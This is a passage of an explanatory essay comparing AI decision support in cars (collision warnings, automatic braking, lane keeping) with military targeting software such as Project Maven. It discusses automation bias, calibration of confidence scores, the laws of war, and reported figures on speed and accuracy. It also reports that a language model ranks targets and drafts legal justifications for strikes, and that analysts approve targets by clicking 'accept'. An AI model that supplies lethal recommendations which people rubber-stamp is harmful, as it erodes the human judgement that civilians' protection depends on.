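# AI Decision Support for Drivers and Military Targeting Staff: Machines That Prepare Time-Critical Human Decisions

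## What the machine does and what is left to the person

AI decision support is software that collects data, infers what the data probably mean and gives a person a warning, a ranking or a recommendation. The person then makes the decision. Drivers and military targeting staff usually have only seconds or minutes to do so, whereas a physician using a diagnostic program can often ask a colleague first. Their sensors also deliver more data than anyone could look through in that time, so the machine does most of the detecting and sorting, and the person comes in near the end. Researchers know more about drivers than about targeting staff because driving produces crash records and other large public datasets, while knowledge of targeting comes from laboratory studies, official statements and journalism.

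A driver on a motorway is looking down at the navigation screen when the car ahead brakes. A radar and a camera detect that the gap is shrinking, software estimates that a collision is likely, and the car sounds a tone and lights up a red symbol on the dashboard. The driver looks up and has a second or two to brake, steer, or see that the other car is turning off and no action is needed.

In a military headquarters, software searches video and images of an area too large for any team to watch and shows an analyst a ranked list of candidate targets. These are objects or persons that the system proposes for human review before anyone decides to strike. The analyst opens the top entry, looks at the attached material, and has a few minutes to pass the entry on, reject it or ask for more information.

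The driver and the targeting analyst each start from a machine's conclusion rather than from the evidence. They have to judge it within a time budget, the time between the machine's output and the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. The conclusion may be a false alarm, with no real hazard or valid target present. The machine may also miss a real hazard or target and report nothing. The driver can look through the windscreen, which is an independent check because it uses information the machine did not use, so eye and radar are less likely to make the same mistake. An analyst who has only the images that the software has already processed is looking at the same evidence again, and a decoy or a blurred frame may mislead both the analyst and the software.

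### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split tasks like these into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the driver's case, the radar and camera acquire the information, and software analyses it by estimating whether the two cars will collide. The driver chooses whether to brake or steer, and then does it. The analyst's software also acquires and analyses information, using different sensors and algorithms, and it too does not carry out the action.

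In a system with "high automation, low autonomy", the machine does nearly all the acquiring and analysing, while a person keeps authority over the decision and the action. Automation here means the share of a task that the machine performs, which can differ from stage to stage. Autonomy means the machine's authority to decide and act without a person's consent.

Real systems divide the task between machine and person at different points. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for information acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low for execution, which a human controls. Its operator keeps less of the task than the analyst with the list, although one could say that a human makes the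 final decision in both cases.

The border between analysing and deciding is also less clear than the scheme suggests. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battlefield where participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The experimenters classed a plain list of possible pairings, with distances and similar facts, as automation of information. They classed a list ranked by priority as automation of the decision, in the lowest of three grades. (The higher grades showed the three best options, or only the best one.) By that standard, the analyst's ranked list already contains part of the decision. The analyst may reject any entry, but the ranking determines which candidates get attention first and, when time runs out, which get none. Collision warnings are similarly ambiguous, since a display of the distance to the car ahead only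 informs the driver, while a flashing brake symbol is close to an instruction.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo base a design rule on this distinction. They argue that designers can automate the first two stages to a very high level, especially if the algorithms are highly reliable. Where lives are at stake, they want only moderate automation of the decision, with a human who takes part in the steps leading up to it and makes the final choice. This is because a tool that only informs keeps the raw data in view and lets the person weigh the options, whereas someone who receives a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives. Their reasoning is persuasive for a screen with a dozen units on it, but weaker for the analyst, whose software exists because nobody can view the raw data. If the analysis mislabels a lorry as a missile launcher, or misses the launcher, "information only" support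 will pass on the error too.

### The same words with other meanings

Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, also use automation and autonomy as their two axes but define them differently. Their automation scale has five levels. At Level 1 the machine offers options and the human decides. At Level 2 it makes one proposal and executes it if the human approves, at Level 3 it executes unless the human vetoes, at Level 4 it executes and then informs the human, and at Level 5 it acts without informing anyone. They define automation broadly, as the extent of the machine's contribution to the joint performance, but the levels reflect only who chooses and who executes. A system that screens a whole province and then offers a list is therefore at Level 1, along with a program that suggests diagnoses when a physician types in symptoms.

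Autonomy in their sense has little to do with permission to act. It measures how independent the machine is in the way it works, and they assess it with four questions. Can a user trace how the system gets from input to output? Does the same input always lead to the same output? Can the system learn from experience? Can it widen its own input, for instance by drawing on other systems? The answers place a system on one of five levels, each of which adds one property to the level below:

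- Level 1 is transparent and fully determined, like a simple calculator.
- Level 2 is opaque, though the same input still gives the same output.
- Level 3 is also indeterminate, so that the output can vary.
- Level 4 also learns.
- Level 5 is also open to data that nobody defined in advance.

On these scales, a targeting system that learned from analysts' past verdicts and took in new data feeds as they appeared would have the lowest automation and the highest autonomy, the reverse of the "high automation, low autonomy" label for the same machine.

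Simmler and Frischknecht's example of Level 4, a system that draws on a machine-learning algorithm, does not always fit that level. A neural network can learn before release and stay fixed afterwards. It then gives the same answer to the same image every time and no longer learns from experience, so by their own four questions it belongs on Level 2, opaque but determined. Their axis still covers something that the four stages leave out, namely how hard it is to trace a machine's steps. This matters for responsibility, which concerns them, because the harder the steps are to trace, the harder it is for anyone to explain or answer for the result. For example, an analyst can have full authority to reject a candidate target but no way of finding out why the software proposed it.

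Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list of ten levels, which range from human control to full computer autonomy. He replaces this single scale with two dimensions, automation and human control, and urges designers to seek a high degree of both. For example, a surgical robot's automation lets the surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places. He thinks the four-stage model improves on the ten levels but still implies that full automation is the goal. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the fact that Parasuraman, one of the model's creators, and his co-authors used it in 2007 to argue for holding back the automation of dangerous decisions.

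How much Shneiderman's argument helps the driver and the analyst depends on how much time they have. In medicine, law or portfolio management, he writes, people may have time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or probe more deeply. He reserves a separate region of his diagram, with high automation and low human control, for devices that must act at once: airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons. Because he sees no time for human intervention there, he asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He therefore shows that high automation and high human control can go together, but not that they can do so within two seconds. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accepts the idea but calls his framework "programmatic", meaning that it sets a goal but still needs an account of the mechanism. Xu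 (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, keeps the goal and insists that humans retain the leading role and ultimate authority. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo wrote in 2007 that the ability to override lethal systems would always be a human responsibility. If Shneiderman is right about defensive weapons, that responsibility must in some cases rest with whoever switches the system on, because nobody has time to override it afterwards.

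### Where the machine acts first

The label "high automation, low autonomy" fits some car functions badly. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. It runs through all four stages without anyone's approval, so it has autonomy in the sense defined above, though only over one act and for a moment. Engineers made the real choice earlier, when they set the conditions under which the brakes come on. Lane keeping assistance is a milder case, because it steers a drifting car back towards its lane unless the driver overrides it. The driver therefore has a veto but gives no prior consent.

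*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, is the source of Levels 0 to 5. The levels cover only systems that perform part or all of the driving task "on a sustained basis". The taxonomy excludes warnings. It also excludes automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping assistance, because they intervene only momentarily in a potentially hazardous situation and do not change the driver's role. A function that steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane meets the criterion. If the car also controls its speed continuously while the driver supervises, it is operating at SAE Level 2, partial driving automation.

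The table below applies these vocabularies to the systems mentioned so far. The levels follow from the definitions of Simmler and Frischknecht, who did not grade these systems themselves.

| System | What the person does | Automation level after Simmler and Frischknecht | SAE International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Decides and acts | 1 at most | Outside the levels |
| Ranked list of candidate targets | Reviews, selects or rejects | 1 | Not a road vehicle |
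| THAAD | Controls the execution | About 2 | Not a road vehicle |
| Lane keeping assistance | Drives, and can override | 3 | Outside the levels |
| AEB | Drives, and learns of the braking as it happens | About 4 | Outside the levels |
| Partial driving automation | Supervises constantly, and can override | 3 | Level 2 |

The grades for AEB depend on what counts as the task. An emergency stop is almost fully automatic when considered alone, but within driving as a whole it is a rare event in a journey that the driver otherwise handles by hand. Simmler and Frischknecht prefer to classify a lasting collaboration rather than a single act, which would bring them closer to SAE's approach.

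SAE International also defines its levels by the role the design gives the person, whatever the person actually does. According to the standard, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed "still has the role of driver". Shneiderman counts the SAE levels among his examples of misleading one-dimensional thinking. This gap between role and conduct may be a bigger problem for a study of human decisions. With AEB, the driver is already steering, and should be watching the road, when the system brakes. Under partial driving automation, the driver watches a machine drive, perhaps for an hour, and must notice when it goes wrong.

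### How the person can fail

Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial process control with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She saw problems with both tasks. Skills decay without use, so a once experienced operator may perform like a novice when taking over, just when the situation calls for more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the computer decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can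 only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the company may have installed the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough for the job. She saw no use in a human for failures that unfold within a few seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response, and if none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The same reasoning applies to AEB. Xu still lists degraded manual skills and reduced awareness of the situation among the problems that AI systems may share with older automation.

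Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on its silence, when other available information shows that the machine is wrong. It produces errors of commission, as when an analyst passes on a candidate target although the attached image shows an ordinary lorry, and errors of omission, as when a driver does not brake for a visible obstacle because no warning has sounded. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that imperfect decision aids lead to both kinds of error. It also covers complacency, a related problem in which people doing several tasks at once give too little attention to the automated one. According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

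Under this definition, a person can show automation bias only if they have "other available information". If an analyst sees only the system's label and score, and these are wrong, approving the strike is a terrible mistake but not automation bias, because the analyst had no means of knowing better. Training the analyst to be more sceptical would do little to prevent this, but a second source of information might. The rates of automation bias measured in experiments therefore depend on what participants are allowed to check.

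Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's advice although it is more reliable than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster were especially averse to the algorithm if they had seen it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human. This is because people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Choosing a forecaster is slower than reacting to an alarm, so the finding cannot be applied to drivers or military targeting staff without further evidence. An ignored alert is also not always a sign of aversion, since a driver whose car has warned of parked vehicles on every bend may have good reason to discount the next warning.

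### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Many designers hope to reduce such errors with support that changes during use, which is called adaptive or adaptable depending on who makes the change. Adaptive support adjusts the kind, amount or timing of its help by itself. For example, a car might warn earlier when a camera shows that the driver is looking down. With adaptable support, the user makes the change, for example by setting the warning distance to "early" or by setting the targeting software to show only candidates above a certain score. The dissertation *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the right to make such changes "invocation authority" and notes that a human and a computer can also share it, with each proposing changes for the other to approve.

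Simmler and Frischknecht use "adaptable" in the remaining sense, which concerns the model itself: the system learns from its experience. Such learning alone makes a system neither adaptive nor adaptable in the usage above. A network that improves by learning from recordings from thousands of cars may still warn every driver at the same moment and in the same way. A fixed rule that gives the warning earlier when the driver looks away, however, adapts to its user without learning.

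Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect adaptive and adaptable support to avoid some problems of fixed automation, such as over-reliance and loss of skill. A system can adjust its support based on critical events, a model of the operator, or measurements of the operator's performance and bodily state. They also acknowledge Billings and Woods's 1994 objection that a system that changes its behaviour during use may become harder to predict. This is a serious problem for a driver with two seconds to respond, because a warning that comes at a different moment from last time takes some of those seconds to interpret.

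## How cars and targeting systems prepare a decision

A collision warning and a ranked list of candidate targets both result from a series of calculations. The software discards most of the data along the way, and an error at an early step carries into later ones. The steps therefore determine which errors a driver or an analyst can notice.

Most public knowledge of these steps comes from people who build, buy or use the systems. A car manual describes how a function should work, and a general's speech describes how well his command claims its software performs. Neither shows how often the software is right on a wet road at night or in a war. The best-documented targeting software comes from Project Maven, which the US military started in 2017 to bring AI into intelligence and targeting. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina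 Manson's book on the project, notes that Maven's budget is secret and that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adds that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, which makes Maven's main software.

### From radar echo to emergency braking

A car's radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure the distance to an object. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching. Radar measures direction less precisely and gives little information about what the object is. A camera is better for both, but with a single camera, software has to estimate distance from cues such as the apparent size of a car or the point where its wheels meet the road. Many manufacturers therefore combine the two sensors, while some rely on cameras alone.

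The first step is detection. A neural network trained on labelled pictures searches each camera image and draws boxes around anything that resembles a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Each box has a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for a better fit between the pixels and the label. The radar adds a list of echoes, many of them from bridges, signposts and manhole covers. A stationary car in the lane can produce much the same echo as a metal sign above the road. If the software braked for every echo from a stationary object, it would make emergency stops on empty roads. Designers can prevent this by programming the software to ignore such echoes unless the camera confirms an obstacle, but then the car may not respond to an overturned lorry that the network fails to recognise.

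A single detection is unreliable, because the network may detect a cyclist in one image and miss them in the next. Tracking software therefore links detections over time. It predicts where an object should be a fraction of a second later, looks for a detection near that place, and corrects its estimate with a weighted average of the prediction and the new measurement. If a detection is missing, the track can continue for a few images on prediction alone. A new track usually has to match several detections before the software treats the object as real, which reduces false alarms but delays the warning. At 20 images a second, requiring five matches takes about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels about 6 metres.

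The software then projects the car's own path from its speed, steering angle and rate of turn, and the paths of other objects from their tracks. If two paths overlap, it calculates the time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

For example, a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is 30 metres behind another travelling at 15 metres per second. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds.

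This formula is correct only if both speeds stay constant. If the car in front is braking at 6 metres per second squared, the gap closes by 10*t* + 3*t*² metres in *t* seconds, and the cars collide after 1.9 seconds instead of 3. The formula also misses the danger when a driver follows too closely at the same speed as the car in front, because the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even if the gap is only 5 metres. Designers can include the other car's deceleration in the calculation or add a minimum gap. But the software has to derive deceleration from several speed measurements, so the deceleration figure arrives later and is less accurate than the speed.

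Predicted paths are even less certain. As a car approaches a bend, a straight projection of its path may run into a vehicle parked on the outside of the curve. The conflict disappears when the driver turns the wheel, but a warning may already have sounded. Sensors can measure the movement of a pedestrian at the kerb, but not whether the person intends to cross.

Because of these uncertainties, cars usually respond in stages. The thresholds vary with manufacturer and speed, but a system might warn the driver at 2.5 seconds to collision, prepare the brakes at 1.5 seconds and brake fully below 1 second. To prepare the brakes, a pump raises the pressure and moves the pads close to the discs, so the car slows sooner once the driver presses the pedal. Some systems also increase the braking force if the driver presses too gently.

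The system warns before it brakes because an unnecessary tone is only annoying, while an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway may cause a crash with the car behind. The system can also be more certain that a collision is coming as the gap shrinks, because fewer manoeuvres could still prevent it. By the time AEB acts, the driver has few good options left, so it takes little of the decision away from the driver. At higher speeds, however, braking this late may only soften the impact.

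A driver can override the warning by ignoring it. Brake preparation hardly affects the car's motion, so there is little to override. In many cars, drivers can cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) by pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply, and can switch it off in a menu, though often only until the next start. Few drivers could hear a warning, judge it to be false and cancel the braking within a second. Overriding by steering or accelerating is more useful to a driver who has already seen the obstacle and is swerving around it.

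### Lane warnings, corrections and centring

Lane functions rely mainly on the camera. Software picks out the pixels that probably belong to lane markings, converts their positions in the image into positions on the road, and fits a curve to each line. The curve gives the car's distance from the line, the angle between the line and the car's direction of travel, and the bend of the road ahead. From the first two the software can calculate the time to line crossing:

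time to line crossing = distance from wheel to line ÷ sideways speed towards the line

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a straight road, with its front wheel half a metre from the line, and is drifting towards the line at an angle of one degree. Its sideways speed is about 0.52 metres per second, so the wheel will reach the line in just under a second. At half a degree, it would take almost two seconds. A small error in the measured angle can therefore make a warning come far too early or too late. On a curve, the software must also allow for the bend.

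A lane departure warning uses this result only to sound a tone or vibrate the steering wheel. The car keeps drifting until the driver steers. The driver can override the warning by ignoring it, or prevent it by switching on the indicator beforehand, which most systems treat as a sign that the driver means to change lanes.

Lane keeping assistance goes further and applies a corrective torque, a brief turning force from the power steering motor. Some cars brake the wheels on one side instead. Designers keep the torque low enough for the driver to overrule it by holding the wheel. But the driver has to notice the correction first, and it may come while they are steering around a cyclist without having indicated.

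Continuous centring compares the car's position with the middle of the lane many times a second and steers to reduce the difference, even when the car is not approaching a line. The driver can override it by turning the wheel more firmly. Depending on the model, centring then resumes by itself or stays off until the driver reactivates it. If it stays off, a driver who has corrected the steering once may wrongly believe that the car is still steering itself.

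Snow, low sun, worn paint or leftover markings at roadworks can make line detection fail. If a warning system loses the line, the car stays silent, as it does when all is well. A symbol on the dashboard may change colour, but a driver who is drifting off the road is probably not looking at it. If lane centring loses the line, the steering support stops or follows the wrong marking, and the driver must suddenly take over a task the system was performing.

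### From detections to a ranked list

Targeting software begins in much the same way, with a neural network that draws a box around an aircraft or vehicle in a satellite image or drone video and adds a label and a score. Early versions lacked the steady tracking that drivers take for granted. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that in the first trials, in Somalia, the software assessed each video frame separately. The markings flickered on and off and appeared on everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The developers also had to choose between an open box and a solid blob, which could hide details an analyst needed to check the marking, such as whether a person had a weapon on their shoulder.

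Next, the software plots the detection on a map with its time and compares it with other intelligence, such as a radio signal from the same spot, a radar image, an older photograph or a written report. A match makes the detection more credible if the sources are independent. If one analyst labelled a building as a headquarters ten years ago and three databases copied the label, their agreement adds no evidence. The match may also be wrong, because a phone signal and a vehicle detected 200 metres and ten minutes apart may be unrelated.

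Users can partly control what the software reports. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir claims that MetaConstellation, one of its data platforms, can send a notification whenever the data satisfy a rule the user has defined. This is adaptable support in the sense used above. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance which events the analyst on duty will be notified about.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that US soldiers rehearse in the Scarlet Dragon exercises: find potential targets, identify and locate them, filter out all but the "lawful valid targets", set priorities, assign the targets to firing units and fire. Software can rank the remaining candidates by their military importance, by how soon they may move or by the strength of the evidence. These criteria can conflict. A missile launcher that may leave in five minutes is urgent even if the evidence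 for it is poor, and an analyst could not tell from its rank alone which of those two facts had put it there.

Probasco lists the legal filter before the priorities. If both steps run through the same screen, an analyst who opens a ranked list of targets needs to know whether someone has already checked that they are lawful or whether that is the analyst's job.

### What a confidence score means

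A score of 0.9 for "military lorry" means that the pixels strongly resemble the pictures that developers labelled as military lorries. There is a 90% chance that the label is right only if the developers have tested the scores on similar images and found that nine out of ten such labels were correct. Engineers call such a score calibrated. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was about 25% accurate in real conditions, although its confidence was 90%. An analyst who treated those scores as probabilities would have expected one in ten labels to be wrong, when the actual number was seven or eight. Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed the result, blamed unsuitable training data.

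Even a calibrated score does not settle the legal status of a person or building. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) restricts attacks on objects to military objectives. These must contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing them must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Software that recognises shapes would probably misjudge both a civilian lorry full of ammunition, which can meet this definition, and a former barracks that now houses families, which does not.

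The same treaty protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. The treaty does not give a percentage at which doubt ends, so a score of 0.7 or 0.9 cannot replace the attacker's judgement. An attack is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The number of people living next to the lorry therefore matters, and the lorry's score does not measure it.

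Scoring people can also make a civilian look like a combatant. In a case that Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* presents as fiction, an army's software gives a 30-year-old man seven out of ten for likely membership in the enemy's forces. The score draws on his social media posts, online contacts, phone calls and journeys near a base. The software classes everyone who scores seven or more as a member, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The story is not evidence of what any real army does, but the weakness is general, because a soldier's brother, doctor or landlord could have similar contacts and take similar routes. The result also depends on where someone sets the cut-off. If it had been eight, the man would not have been on the list.

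The commander is responsible for the judgement. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, explains that commanders must minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon legal counsel, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To answer this, they need to know the source and age of the data, which a label's confidence score does not show.

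### The Maven Smart System

US forces now do much of this work in a software platform called the Maven Smart System. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the platform is only one part of Project Maven. Separate Maven algorithms recognise objects, and the platform displays their results on a map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The map can also outline schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike, if somebody has entered them.

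CSIS bases its description partly on public demonstrations by the Pentagon. A potential target appears in a yellow box, and the user selects it. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other means available for a strike, showing the distance, fuel needed and time to strike for each. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The software helps with the third of the four stages, selecting a decision, although a person still approves each step.

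Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. If analysts use the time they gain to examine evidence, their decisions should improve. But collecting data by hand also forced them to handle each source separately, which gave them a chance to notice a missing date or a contradiction. A combined map makes these problems easier to overlook unless it displays them.

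Manson found that the system's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. She told Hendrix that with Maven, computers were taking over at three of these points, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. Her information dates from 2023 and 2024, and the final decision to strike remained with a person. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) repeats her account of an army targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The anecdote shows how brief a human approval can become, but it is not evidence of automation bias, because nobody has reported whether the targets were wrong.

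Large language models, which process and produce text, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. CSIS lists tools that let users question the system in ordinary language and analyse documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that such models can also take in thousands of detections from the image software and find patterns over time.

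Accounts differ on how close the language models come to choosing targets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that they speed up the processes that allow a quick decision but do not find targets through computer vision. Lyngaas cites several sources who said that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders in the war the United States began against Iran in February 2026. Military Times goes further and reports, without naming a source, that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

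These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a model that never analyses an image can still influence which target a commander considers first by summarising the reports. An error in the summary would also be harder to catch. An analyst can check a box around a lorry by looking at the picture, but to check a summary of a hundred documents, the analyst would have to read them. A machine-written legal justification adds no new evidence about the target, so if the label was wrong, the justification will rest on the wrong label however well it is written.

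The model may also change. During a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Another model would make different mistakes, so users could not fully rely on what they had learned from using Claude.

### Published figures on scale, staff and accuracy

The best-known figures on Maven's scale come from Manson's reporting. CSIS cites her count of 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. In May 2026, GZERO Media reported her saying that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS also cites an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who said that language models made targeting five times faster,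 on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both statements imply a fivefold gain from language models, but both come through Manson and may go back to the same official.

The meaning of "process" is also unclear here. A target might count as processed when the software lists it, when an analyst has reviewed it or when a commander has approved it. It can hardly mean a strike. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the newest official figure, published in October. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war against Iran, an average of just over 500 a day, or about a tenth of the reported capacity.

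Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command until 2025, said in April 2026 that his command had built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with room for more. He was describing his own achievement, but his figure fits the first day of the war, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. However, strike counts do not show how much of the work the AI did. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total need not be due to AI. Planners may have chosen many fixed targets long before the war, in which case the number struck on the first day would depend largely on the supply of aircraft and missiles. Figures from Ukraine come closer to measuring how many targets the AI helps to find. In 2022, according to Kraus, a US Army unit used Maven to pass on 70 potential targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

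Other official figures measure use rather than results. Terrill reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day and that some 5,500 Marines used it in one month in summer 2026. Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir's AI software* quotes the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth. He said in May 2025 that one unit had cut the time from detection to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise, but he did not say how many of the engagements were correct.

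The claim about staff comes from Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. She writes that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. The corps achieved this in exercises, which used simulations and live rounds against practice targets. Probasco does not define "performance" and says that the details of the system are not appropriate to publish. Part of the gain may also come from twenty years of improvements in satellites and networks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for accurate targeting, but she compared staff numbers, and a cell with a hundredth of the staff could take just as long. She also mentions 1,000 decisions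 an hour, a goal of army leaders that some have quoted as a result.

Figures on accuracy are scarcer and older. In March 2026 Military Times reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The numbers came from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, before Palantir announced the addition of Claude. The article does not give the kinds of object, the sensors or the number of images in the test. It also does not explain whether 60% is the share of the software's labels that were right or the share of real objects that it found. The difference matters because an analyst who reviews the images can correct a wrong label but will probably never see an object that the software did not mark.

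The 60% figure may not describe today's system, because accuracy changes with retraining and conditions. Manson told Bateman that in 2022 the image software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that companies retrained it overnight on new pictures. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and developers then improved it. The current software may well do better than 60% in places it has been trained on and worse in a new theatre of war. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, but it does not give a new accuracy rate. The newer official figures cover volume and speed, so they don't measure whether the system has become better at recognising targets.

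The human rate of 84% suggests that reviewers could correct many of the machine's errors, but only if they do as well under the pressure of real operations as they did in the test. Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge the quality of vetting only if the military disclosed how long each decision takes and how many sources support it.

### The two fields compared

Cars and targeting systems differ as much in the age of their data as in their speed. A car measures its surroundings many times a second, so a false detection often disappears before the brakes come on. A targeting database can keep an outdated entry for years after a building's use changes, as may have happened before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The analyst has more time than the driver, but must spend some of it checking whether the information is still correct.

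Mistakes also harm different people. A driver who brakes for a hazard that isn't there endangers the car's occupants and the traffic behind, and learns of the mistake at once. An analyst's mistake can kill people who had no part in the decision, and the analyst may never hear of it. If the car's system misses a real hazard, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, as long as the driver is still watching the road.

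| | Driver assistance | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | A few seconds after a warning, less than one once AEB brakes | Often minutes, sometimes only seconds for a moving target |
| What the person sees | The road itself, plus a tone, a symbol or a movement of the wheel | A map or list with labels and scores, and the images and reports attached to them |
| Cost of a false alarm | Annoyance and less trust in later warnings; after unnecessary braking, possibly a crash from behind | Wasted review time; if a person approves the strike, dead civilians or friendly soldiers |
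| Cost of a miss | A collision or a departure from the lane, unless the driver notices the danger | A surviving enemy weapon that may kill soldiers or civilians |
| Can an error be undone? | The driver can ignore a warning and often cancel braking or steering, but cannot undo a crash | Staff can remove an entry or call off a strike before the weapon's release, and sometimes shortly after it; nobody can undo the strike |

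## Calculating what an alert or a recommendation is worth

Whether a driver should believe a warning, or an analyst should believe a listed target is real, depends on how well the machine separates real cases from harmless ones, how readily it reports a case, and how common real cases are (the base rate). The base rate often has the largest effect, although it does not appear on any screen. A person who checks the machine's output can improve the result greatly if the check brings in new information, but hardly at all if it does not.

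### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes any detector, human or machine, that sorts uncertain observations into two classes. Besides misses and false alarms, the detector can produce hits, when it reports a real hazard, and correct rejections, when it does not report a harmless case. The hit rate is the share of real hazards it reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it reports. People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which can be hundreds of times larger.

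The theory assumes that the detector reduces each observation to one number, the strength of the evidence for a hazard. Hazards usually produce higher numbers than harmless cases, but a car parked on the outside of a bend may briefly produce a higher number than a cyclist who is about to swerve. A graph of how often each number occurs has two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless cases and one for hazards. The detector's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations (a measure of each curve's width). At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the detector does no better than chance. The detector raises the alarm when the number exceeds a threshold.

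Because the curves overlap, a lower threshold flags more hazards but also more harmless cases. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, simulated a detector at two thresholds with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.3). Lowering the threshold increased the share of real cases it caught from 87% to 99.6%, but also increased the share of harmless cases that triggered false alarms from 13% to 65%. To reduce both misses and false alarms, designers have to raise the sensitivity, for example with a better sensor.

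The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each error costs:

β = odds against a real case × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

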